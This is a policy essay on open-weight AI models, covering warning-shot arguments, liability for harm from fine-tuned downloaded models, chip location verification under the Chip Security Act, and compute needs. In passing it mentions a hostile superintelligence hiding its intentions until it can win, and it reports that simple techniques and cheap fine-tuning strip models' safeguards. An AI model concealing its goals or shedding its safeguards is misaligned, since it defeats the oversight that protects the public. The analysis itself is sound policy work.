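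Alexander thinks waiting would leave it too late to stop a hostile superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He is less worried that an open model would be the first to try. For several years, the best closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones, and if their developers learn to make them safe, they could help people prepare for dangerous open models. Hedlin cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability.

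Alexander expects plenty of warning about hacking. Criminals already hack hundreds of people every day, and if open models made hacking much worse, there would be billions of dollars in damage, then lawsuits and a panic, and then a ban. He cannot imagine a government standing by while the internet collapsed.

Biological attacks are more frightening, but Alexander notes that most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median attack in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed no one. He also argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and this would be enough to make the government "go into panic mode and ban everything".

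Alexander's strongest counterargument to his own view is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the danger may go from slight to enormous before anyone attempts an attack, with no small disaster in between. He accepts this risk, but thinks AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

The chance of a warning attack depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt). Suppose AI takes a year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. With one attack every two years, the chance of no warning during that year is about 61 percent. If AI raises the rate to three attacks a year, the chance falls to 5 percent, which supports Alexander. But if the whole change takes only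 three months, the chance is 47 percent even at the higher rate.

An attack might also fail to provide a useful warning. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so an attack with it can stay small, but the first successful attack with a contagious virus could become a pandemic. Millions of people died of COVID-19 even though governments reacted strongly. If the attacker used a private copy of a model, investigators might not discover that AI had helped.

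A ban after the first incident would also leave the model used in it in circulation. Alexander's plan is therefore safest if the models published by then can do only limited damage, even after people who hold the weights have trained them further for years. He admits that accepting billion-dollar hacks or anthrax deaths sounds callous. But he thinks a campaign for an early ban would fail and use up the political capital of people worried about superintelligence. He also thinks open weights may be valuable enough to deserve a chance, because people who rely entirely on AI companies for access could end up like serfs.

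### Disputed facts

These disagreements depend partly on values, such as how much extra pandemic risk to accept in exchange for freedom, but also on facts that people can investigate. One such fact is whether the authorities can identify someone who misuses a downloaded model. If they usually can, the threat of lawsuits and prison may deter enough people to make withholding weights unnecessary, and governments can find out quickly when a model has contributed to an attack.

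How much compute a holder needs also matters. A model that runs only in a large data centre leaves its user dependent on chips and companies that governments can control, but one that runs on a few cheap computers does not.

Supporters of capability thresholds also need tests that reveal dangerous abilities before a model is published. If the tests are unreliable, a developer has to risk either withholding a harmless model or publishing a dangerous one. Alexander's first incident may then be the earliest clear warning.

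The last is how quickly potential victims can protect themselves. If software companies can fix most serious flaws in the few months before open models catch up, the hacking risk from free release may be tolerable. Vaccines and better ventilation would take much longer to reach everyone, so the same delay might be far too short to protect people against biological threats.

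## Can a court reach someone who runs downloaded weights?

Suppose an attacker downloads a Chinese model, fine-tunes away its refusals, and runs it at home to break into a Lyon hospital's network. The hospital loses 20 million euros, and a patient dies because her doctors cannot open her records. The obvious defendants are the attacker and the model's developer. If the attacker had used a closed service, the hospital and the patient's family could also have tried suing the company that ran it.

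Breaking into a hospital's computer systems is illegal whatever tool the attacker uses, so a claim against the attacker does not depend on the model. The claimants must find the attacker, get a court to hear the case, and hope the attacker can pay. To win against the developer, they must also show which model the attacker used, that it made a difference, and that the developer is responsible for a copy that somebody else altered.

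### Finding the attacker

The operator of a closed service usually has the user's account name and payment details, and perhaps a record of the conversation, and a court can order it to hand them over. The developer of a downloaded model has none of these, so police have to rely on the traces that any hacker may leave, such as a ransom payment, a rented server or a boast to a friend.

Such traces are sometimes enough to identify someone. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone can download, to make obscene images of children. Running the model at home did not hide him from the police, who learned of him because Instagram had reported his account for distributing such images. A careful hacker who works through other people's machines, from a country that does not help foreign police, is much harder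 to catch.

### Which model, and did it matter?

Investigators who seize the attacker's computer may find the weights on its disk. Without the computer, they have little evidence of which model was used, because malicious code rarely shows its source, and even defenders of open weights such as Microsoft (2026) admit that modified copies are hard to trace. A claim against the developer will therefore often fail unless somebody first finds the attacker.

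The claimants must then show that the model made the attack possible, or at least contributed to it. A court would probably reject the argument that the attacker would otherwise have used another open model, much as it would not excuse a shop for selling a weapon to an obvious criminal just because the shop next door would have done the same. The developer has a better argument if the attacker was a skilled hacker who could have broken in without AI.

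### The new European product law

In Europe, the family's best route to the developer may be the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came out too early, so they fall under the 1985 law, which left it uncertain whether software is a product.

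The directive compensates only individuals, so the hospital cannot use it to recover its 20 million euros. The patient's family can claim for her death, and someone whose private photographs the attacker destroyed could claim the cost of restoring them. The directive also excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy, which are among the most common results of hacking. Victims can still sue for these under national law, but they usually have to prove fault.

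The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product however the developer supplies it. It excludes information and "the mere source code of software". It does not mention model weights, so a developer could argue that a file of numbers is only information until somebody loads it into a program. The family could answer that the weights determine nearly everything the program does. That seems the better argument, but a court would have to decide.

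The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This covers a student who uploads a model as a hobby and, in principle, a non-profit organisation. Moonshot has a weaker claim to the exemption because it sells access to its models as well as giving away the weights, and a supply can be commercial even when it is free. The directive also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may freely use, change and redistribute. Many open-weight models may not fit this description because they have restrictive licences or unpublished training code.

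**Was the model defective?** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The family would argue that the model was defective from the day of its release because anyone could remove its safeguards. A warning in the licence would not fully answer that argument, since a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing its dangers. In most cases it is a defence that nobody knew of the problem, but the developer could not easily claim this because researchers have described the removal of safeguards for years.

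The developer's strongest reply is that the attacker committed a crime. Courts must consider foreseeable uses of a product, including some misuse, but the directive's examples of misuse involve distracted machine operators and children. Elsewhere, the directive links foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and hacking a hospital, though predictable, is unlawful.

A developer may still be liable after an attacker fine-tunes its model. It has a defence if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It could say, for example, that the model refused to help hackers until the attacker retrained it. But this defence fails if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which under the directive includes any that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Open licences usually allow anyone to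 modify the model, so the family could argue that the developer authorised the fine-tuning and remains responsible for the result.

This argument could decide many cases about open models, but no court can rule on it until the directive applies. The developer would point out that manufacturers do not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or failing to forbid it. It could also argue that permission to adapt a model does not cover turning it into a hacking tool, especially if the licence bans illegal use.

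Where no other safety rule sets the test, a change counts as a substantial modification only if it increases the danger and alters the product in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. Oddly, a developer that predicted in its assessment that people would strip out the safeguards might therefore find it harder to argue that the altered model is a new product than a developer that never considered the matter.

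A company that substantially modifies a model and sells it becomes a manufacturer itself. The attacker in Lyon does not, because using a model at home to commit a crime is presumably not a commercial activity. A volunteer who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result online for free does not become a manufacturer either. The directive therefore covers businesses that adapt open models much better than it covers the people most likely to make a model dangerous on purpose.

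**Proof.** A European court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely, and the developer must then rebut this. However, the developer of a downloaded model can hand over its training records and safety tests but not the attacker's conversations with the model, which it never had.

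In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including for businesses such as the hospital. The Commission later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. A revived law might help the hospital sue a careless developer or hosting company, but it would add little to a claim against the attacker, whose fault is obvious once someone has found them.

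### American lawsuits over closed models

American plaintiffs are already suing AI companies for harm to people who never used their products. *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Edelson PC filed in San Francisco for a woman called Jane Doe, accuses OpenAI of negligence, supplying a defective product, and negligent entrustment. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to someone the giver knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. Doe alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

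Negligent entrustment fits a closed service because the company can learn that a customer is dangerous from what that customer writes. A developer that publishes weights usually does not know who has downloaded them, which removes much of the basis for such a claim.

Florida has sued OpenAI on ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the product claims as the most consequential, because the court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, claimants can argue that its design was defective without showing that OpenAI was careless. A downloaded model looks more like a product than ChatGPT does, since the user receives a file to keep, but the developer has no further part in what the user does with it.

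California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's testing of its models was flawed and lacked proper oversight (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

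Bonta wants responsibility to fall on "the people who create and operate these machines". OpenAI did both in the Hugging Face case, but in Lyon one party created the model and another operated it. California's success would encourage courts to hold operators responsible for what their AI does, and the operator of a downloaded model is the person who downloaded it.

The developer of an open model would probably argue that the attacker's crime was a separate cause of the harm. American courts often accept this argument, but not if the crime was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. Developers know that some people will remove the safeguards from open models. Mark MacCarthy notes in Tech Policy Press that removing them sometimes takes only minutes. The claimant would still have to show that publishing the model was careless, given its benefits to everyone else. That would be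 hard for an ordinary model, but easier for one that had done well in the developer's own tests of hacking ability.

Giving a model away does not excuse its developer from liability. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that the opposite assumption relies on charitable immunity, a discredited theory under which charities were not liable for harm they caused. Ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has no such exception for gifts. Choi's argument removes this defence, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

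### Bills that would make developers liable

Some lawmakers and campaigners want to reduce what victims must prove. In October, Rep. Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The patient's family is a third party because it never dealt with the company. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability.

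The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on AI, has drafted a stricter bill for the states. It would make the developer of a frontier model pay for all the catastrophic harm the model causes, without requiring victims to prove a defect. If several frontier developers worked on the model, a victim could collect the whole sum from any of them. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. The draft also includes a clause on the responsibilities of developers that release open weights.

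Under such a law, victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, but they would still have to show that it caused the harm. Because the strict rule covers only catastrophes, it might not help the family in Lyon. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute covers product liability more generally. Its definition of a frontier model takes into account what the model can do after fine-tuning, so a developer could not avoid the law just because its model needed further training to become dangerous.

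AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the places that have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification of their models. It argues that such reforms would discourage companies from publishing their best models. That is a real drawback, and it mainly affects developers with assets in America. A Chinese developer without American assets has less reason to change its plans, so a state could end up with fewer American open models and just as many Chinese ones.

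It is unclear whether the SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions would cover what a stranger's fine-tuned copy does. In their November statement, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office and the other sponsors promised civil penalties for violations but did not mention modified models, and they were still asking for comments on the text. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they may deter a developer without compensating anyone. The Senate's September proposal for a duty of care is similarly unclear. Stan reports that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, which might influence how courts define carelessness even if the bill gave victims no new right to sue.

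The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls for a "safe harbor for open weights" that would protect developers from antitrust law, not from these claims. American laboratories want permission to cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

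A victim of misuse could still sue a laboratory that accepted this bargain. The laboratory could cite the evaluation as evidence of care, which would help against a negligence claim but not against strict liability. If Congress adopted the Manhattan Institute's bargain and a state adopted the Future of Life Institute's bill, a company might have to publish models on schedule and then pay for any catastrophe they caused. Few companies would volunteer for that, so the two proposals would be difficult to combine.

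### Foreign developers and uncollectable judgments

The developer in this example is in China. When a foreign manufacturer's product causes harm, European product law lets victims sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. An ordinary product such as a toaster usually enters Europe through an importer, but the attacker in Lyon downloaded the model directly, so there may be no importer to sue.

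The family might sue the website instead. Under the directive, a distributor can be liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. But Hugging Face could deny that hosting a free file makes it a distributor, and another European law conditionally exempts websites that only connect buyers and sellers. Holding Hugging Face liable would also threaten the distribution of harmless models, since it can't predict what people will do with the millions of files it hosts.

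A US court can normally hear a claim against a foreign company only if the company has deliberately done business in the country or aimed its conduct there. Selling subscriptions to Americans would probably help establish this, but putting a file on a website open to anyone in the world might not. Even if the family won, it would have to collect from the company's assets in Europe or America, or persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

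To recover damages, a claimant would have to find the attacker, identify the model, prove that the model made a difference, hold the developer responsible for the altered copy, get a court to hear the case and collect the money. If each step had a 50% chance of success, only one claim in 64 would succeed, and a developer would expect to pay about 310,000 euros for 20 million euros of harm. The real odds will vary from case to case, but they would have to be much better than even at every step for the threat of such lawsuits to make a foreign developer take enough care.

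A claim against the attacker faces fewer obstacles, but the attacker often has no assets a court can collect. The European directive lets governments set up funds to compensate victims when nobody liable can pay, preferably without public money. A fund would help the family but would not deter future attackers. The directive also forbids caps on what a manufacturer owes, but the manufacturer's liability generally ends ten years after the product reaches the market, and copies of a model can circulate for much longer.

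The family may do better by suing the company that made the hospital's vulnerable equipment. If a product was defective because of a security flaw, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited it. The family doesn't need to know who the attacker was or which model the attacker used. This resembles Buterin's suggestion of making the owners of hacked equipment liable, except that the maker pays. The claim works only if the flaw made the product less safe than people were entitled to expect, so it would not help if the attacker tricked an employee into revealing a password.

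### Buterin's concession on open models

Vitalik Buterin acknowledged the common worry that making deployers liable would not work for open models, but considered it manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. If they turned out to be open, he wrote, deployer liability would not be very useful but would do little harm. He thought the same about developer liability, though he added that having to fine-tune an open model before misusing it is a "speed-bump".

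His prediction about closed models has held so far, but only narrowly. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that even sceptics thought Kimi K3 "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026, and K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the frontier. The prediction is also less reassuring about misuse than about a runaway superintelligence, because a criminal needs only a model good enough for the crime. Even if an open model could break into only a hundred hospitals when the best closed model could break into a thousand, deployer liability would still not reach the attacker in Lyon.

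In another respect, Buterin conceded too much, because open models have deployers too. The Manhattan Institute notes that any company with servers can offer these models to customers, and that firms from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI do so. Claimants can find these companies, many of which can pay damages. European law lets a victim sue a company that builds a defective non-commercial open model into its own product, even when the model's developer is exempt. Deployer liability could therefore give hosting companies a reason to screen for attacks by people who cannot or do not want to run a large model themselves.

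The claim that holding hosting companies liable would do little harm is more doubtful. Competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing, which leaves little money for monitoring or insurance. If liability made them raise prices or demand identity documents, some honest customers would pay more or lose access, while a determined criminal could switch to a private copy. This harm may be acceptable if most would-be attackers depend on hosting companies, but not if nearly all of them can run the model at home.

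Deployer liability could also encourage companies to publish dangerous weights, since a company that left the hosting to others would not be liable as a deployer for what the hosts' customers did. Developer liability would reduce this incentive, but it would also give companies a legal reason to withhold weights, which Buterin hoped to avoid by making users liable first.

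## Which chips could a hardware control cover?

A court cannot act against the attacker in Lyon until someone identifies them. A control inside a chip can work without anyone knowing who the attacker is, but only if the attacker is using a chip that contains it. The hardware proposal closest to becoming American law is much weaker than a soft pause. It would check where exported chips are, so that fewer end up in China.

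### What a signal delay proves

The main technique relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends a message, or "ping", to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server by cable. Radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, so the limit rises to about 1,500 km if the signal could have gone by radio. Even then, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away.

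Slow networks and winding cables make a chip look further away than it is, but never nearer. A smuggler can add delay but not remove it. GPS is less suitable because it is easier to fake and its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

However, the location estimate is imprecise. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for it, says pings can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. To do that over fibre, the server would need a reply in about 0.8 milliseconds, so it would have to be close to the chip. Supporters therefore propose "landmark" servers in data centres around the world. Chips near a border are the hardest to place. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so pings from a server in Singapore could not show whether a chip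 was in Hanoi or across the border in China.

A ping also does not show who is using the chip or what they are computing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the bill, points out that a chip in Singapore might belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. Someone in Beijing can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could leave the key on a computer in Singapore and take the chip elsewhere. The attacker in Lyon would not need any such trick, because a ping would correctly place the chip in Lyon.

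A ping also cannot stop a computation. The chip keeps working whatever its reply shows, and even if it never replies. Someone would have to go to the building and switch off the machine, unless the chip also had a lock such as the expiring licences that Petrie describes.

### What the Georgetown study found

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares these methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It concludes that pings backed by physical inspections would work best. Pings are more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail in their chips, and cheaper than visiting every site, especially as the number of chips grows.

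*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The two estimates may both be right, because CSET has a larger system in mind. In that system, one body would track where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and inspectors would follow up suspicious results. An independent company would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

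CSET expects such a system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. False alarms could be one difficulty. Suppose regulators ping a million exported chips. Smugglers have taken 1 percent and keep them offline, and 2 percent of the rest fail to reply because of maintenance or network faults. About 10,000 smuggled chips and 20,000 chips with honest owners would then be silent, so two-thirds of the leads would be false. Inspectors could cope by visiting the buildings where thousands of chips had gone silent, but they would have little time to look for small groups, such as eight chips in a garage.

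### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism should reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

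The word "mechanism" is misleading, because it includes periodic visits by auditors as well as software, firmware and hardware. Another option is certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. The Commerce Department would need to choose only one of these options, so it could carry out the Act without putting anything new in a chip.

The committee also relaxed the deadlines. The 2025 version required the first mechanisms within 180 days and gave the government a year to assess stronger ones. The March version extends that assessment to two years. The Commerce Secretary would then have up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, but would no longer be obliged to, because "may" has replaced "shall". If Congress passed the Act this month, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman, who admits having no legal experience,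 also objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection. That seems right, though CSET's combination of pings and inspections would partly solve the problem, since a regulator could ping at any time.

The March version of the Act has a stricter reporting rule. The 2025 version required companies to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The March version calls for a report whenever a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip is somewhere it is allowed to be, so a smuggler could no longer avoid a report just by unplugging the network cable.

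Supporters have tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that Senate leaders had put the Act in a package of amendments with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators then had to agree on a final text, which Rehman expected in December. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the first time, but Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) says committee members still "want included" these measures. In the first week of December, the Act was a strong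 candidate for inclusion in the defence bill but was not yet law.

### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia was more positive in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) gives the same account. Foster says the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's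 request for confirmation.

Other evidence supports Foster. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Alphabet reportedly uses a similar method to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

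Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also changed his position on chip smuggling. In May 2025, he said there was "no evidence" of it (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). On 3 December 2026, he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

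Location checks now look feasible, but critics can more fairly call them untested. Customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia have good reason to run its software properly, so their cooperation is little evidence of how the checks would work on owners who want to cheat. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund complains that trade associations want proof at global scale before anyone deploys the system, which makes the proof impossible to get. CSET sensibly suggests letting companies try different methods and having the government choose among them after a testing period.

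### A new way in for attackers

Critics also worry that a control aimed at smuggled chips would make legitimate users' chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that American and allied governments, armies and hospitals use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn where those chips are or even disable them. Older chips might keep the flaw for years. The group compares the plan to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. A researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

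The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that pings give nobody access to a chip's data and cannot slow or stop its work. It says the software would use channels that data centres already rely on to check their chips, and would reveal less than the temperature and power readings that operators routinely collect. It also notes that the bill rules out any requirement for "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

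This defence works for pings because they can do so little, but a soft pause needs the power to stop chips, which the Action Fund promises to leave out. Criminals who broke into a ping server might steal a list of locations, while those who broke into a licensing system might be able to stop the chips. The critics have some reason to expect a request for that power, since the Senate's 2025 version told officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that unlicensed chips should not be able to start up, and he now plans a bill for next year that would require a valid licence before an advanced chip could connect.

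### Chips outside the system

The March text leaves out chips that stay in the United States and chips that foreign customers already own, unless those customers move them to another country or transfer them. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years, and the chips can run for longer, so many chips sold in 2026 will still be working in the early 2030s. Their owners could install ping software without new hardware, but a stronger lock would usually have to be built into the chip from the start.

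Owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to install anything. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. That is more than the roughly 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence was known to cover in November 2026. If the smuggled chips were as powerful as H100s, they could be split into 8,750 groups of 16, the largest group that the MIRI treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored building.

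Public records probably miss many other cases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. It highlights Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. American officials are investigating the company for smuggling, though Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about it. If Chinese customers were remotely using its chips in a permitted country, pings would not reveal this. New Commerce Department rules address remote access by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

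**Chinese chips.** American law cannot make Huawei put a control in the AI chips it designs. Only the Chinese government could do that, and without its agreement a pause would stop American chips but not Huawei's. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also reports an allegation that Huawei got around American export rules by using front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A strict American mandate could lead foreign customers to switch to Chinese suppliers, which would increase the number of chips outside the system.

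**Gaming cards.** CSIS notes that the 2025 draft excluded consumer hardware and small devices. Buterin's soft pause would also exclude them. But gaming cards can run many of the smaller open-weight models, so this exclusion leaves out many holders of those models.

**Military chips.** Military chips may escape a hardware control even without a formal exemption. Secure data centres often have no connection to outside networks, so they cannot answer pings, and the Act would let them rely on audits or certification instead. Its export rules also don't cover American military chips kept in the United States. Buterin wants the pause switch to cover armies, which would take a separate agreement among governments.

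### How long it would take to cover most compute

Suppose Congress passes a mandate this month and it takes effect at the end of 2027. From then on, a share c of all new computing power contains the mechanism, and older chips never get it. If the world's AI compute doubles every year, the share covered after t years is

c × (1 − 2^(−t)).

| Share of new compute with the mechanism | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | End of 2031 |
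|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 88 percent | 94 percent |
| 80 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent | 70 percent | 75 percent |
| 60 percent | 30 percent | 45 percent | 53 percent | 56 percent |
| 40 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent | 35 percent | 38 percent |

If the mandate applied to 80 percent of new compute, it would cover most of the world's total by about the middle of 2029. If compute grew by only half each year, this would take until 2030. The working life of old chips makes little difference to these dates, because new chips soon outnumber them. Exclusions matter more, because a mandate that covers less than half of new compute would never cover most of the total. The Chip Security Act could easily fall below half, because it leaves out both Chinese chips and chips that stay in America.

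A soft pause would need to cover at least 90 percent of compute. Even if every new chip had the switch, reaching that level would take a little over three years after the switch was developed. If Chinese chips, gaming cards and exempt military chips together made up more than a tenth of new compute, coverage would never reach 90 percent.

Location checks could spread faster, because Nvidia can offer the software to owners of existing chips and refuse to sell more chips to those who decline. The threat of refusal gives Nvidia some influence over a cloud company, but almost none over someone who bought a few used chips and has no plans to buy more.

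Even wide coverage leaves a lot of compute uncovered. In the most favourable row of the table, chips from before the mandate make up only 6 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2031. But they would still provide as much computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2027, less any chips that had worn out.

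## How much computing power does a holder of open weights need?

The chips that a pause fails to stop could be enough for some purposes but not others. Training a new frontier model takes months in a very large data centre, while fine-tuning an existing one can take hours on a few chips. Many kinds of misuse require only inference, which mainly takes enough memory to hold the weights.

### Training and fine-tuning

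Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would finish the run in about five months. The 16 H100s that the MIRI treaty would leave unmonitored would need about 2,500 years.

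Very few organisations can pay for the computing power needed to train a leading model. In mid-2026 the largest data centre had the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and cost about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that presumably includes the cost of serving customers. Someone who downloads open weights gets a trained model without paying for its training.

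Fine-tuning needs far less computing power because it uses much less text. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights on 100 million tokens of its own documents, roughly 750 long books. At six operations per weight per token, this takes 1.8 × 10^19 operations, about a 28-millionth of the largest training run. One H100 could do the arithmetic in about 13 hours, which would cost just over $30 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Fine-tuning every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, so the company might use a few chips for a shorter time.

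Removing safeguards takes little compute compared with other fine-tuning, because the holder doesn't have to teach the model a new ability. With some models the holder may not need to fine-tune at all. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but Epoch AI had a similar experience, meeting no refusals from GLM-5.3 in hacking experiments it ran in the autumn. Limiting a holder's compute would therefore do almost nothing to keep safeguards in place.

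### Fitting a model into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, a holder needs chips with enough memory for all of the model's weights. Developers often store each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, which loses a little accuracy but takes a quarter of the space of the usual 16 bits. A model with one trillion weights then takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the holder needs seven of them to fit the weights.

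The chips also need working memory, mostly for a cache of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text. Seven H100s would have 60 gigabytes left after loading the weights, which is tight. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, is a real model of this size. Its weights take about 520 gigabytes at 4 bits, according to Local AI Master, a website about running models at home. That suggests using eight H100s, which make up one standard server and would leave 120 gigabytes for working memory.

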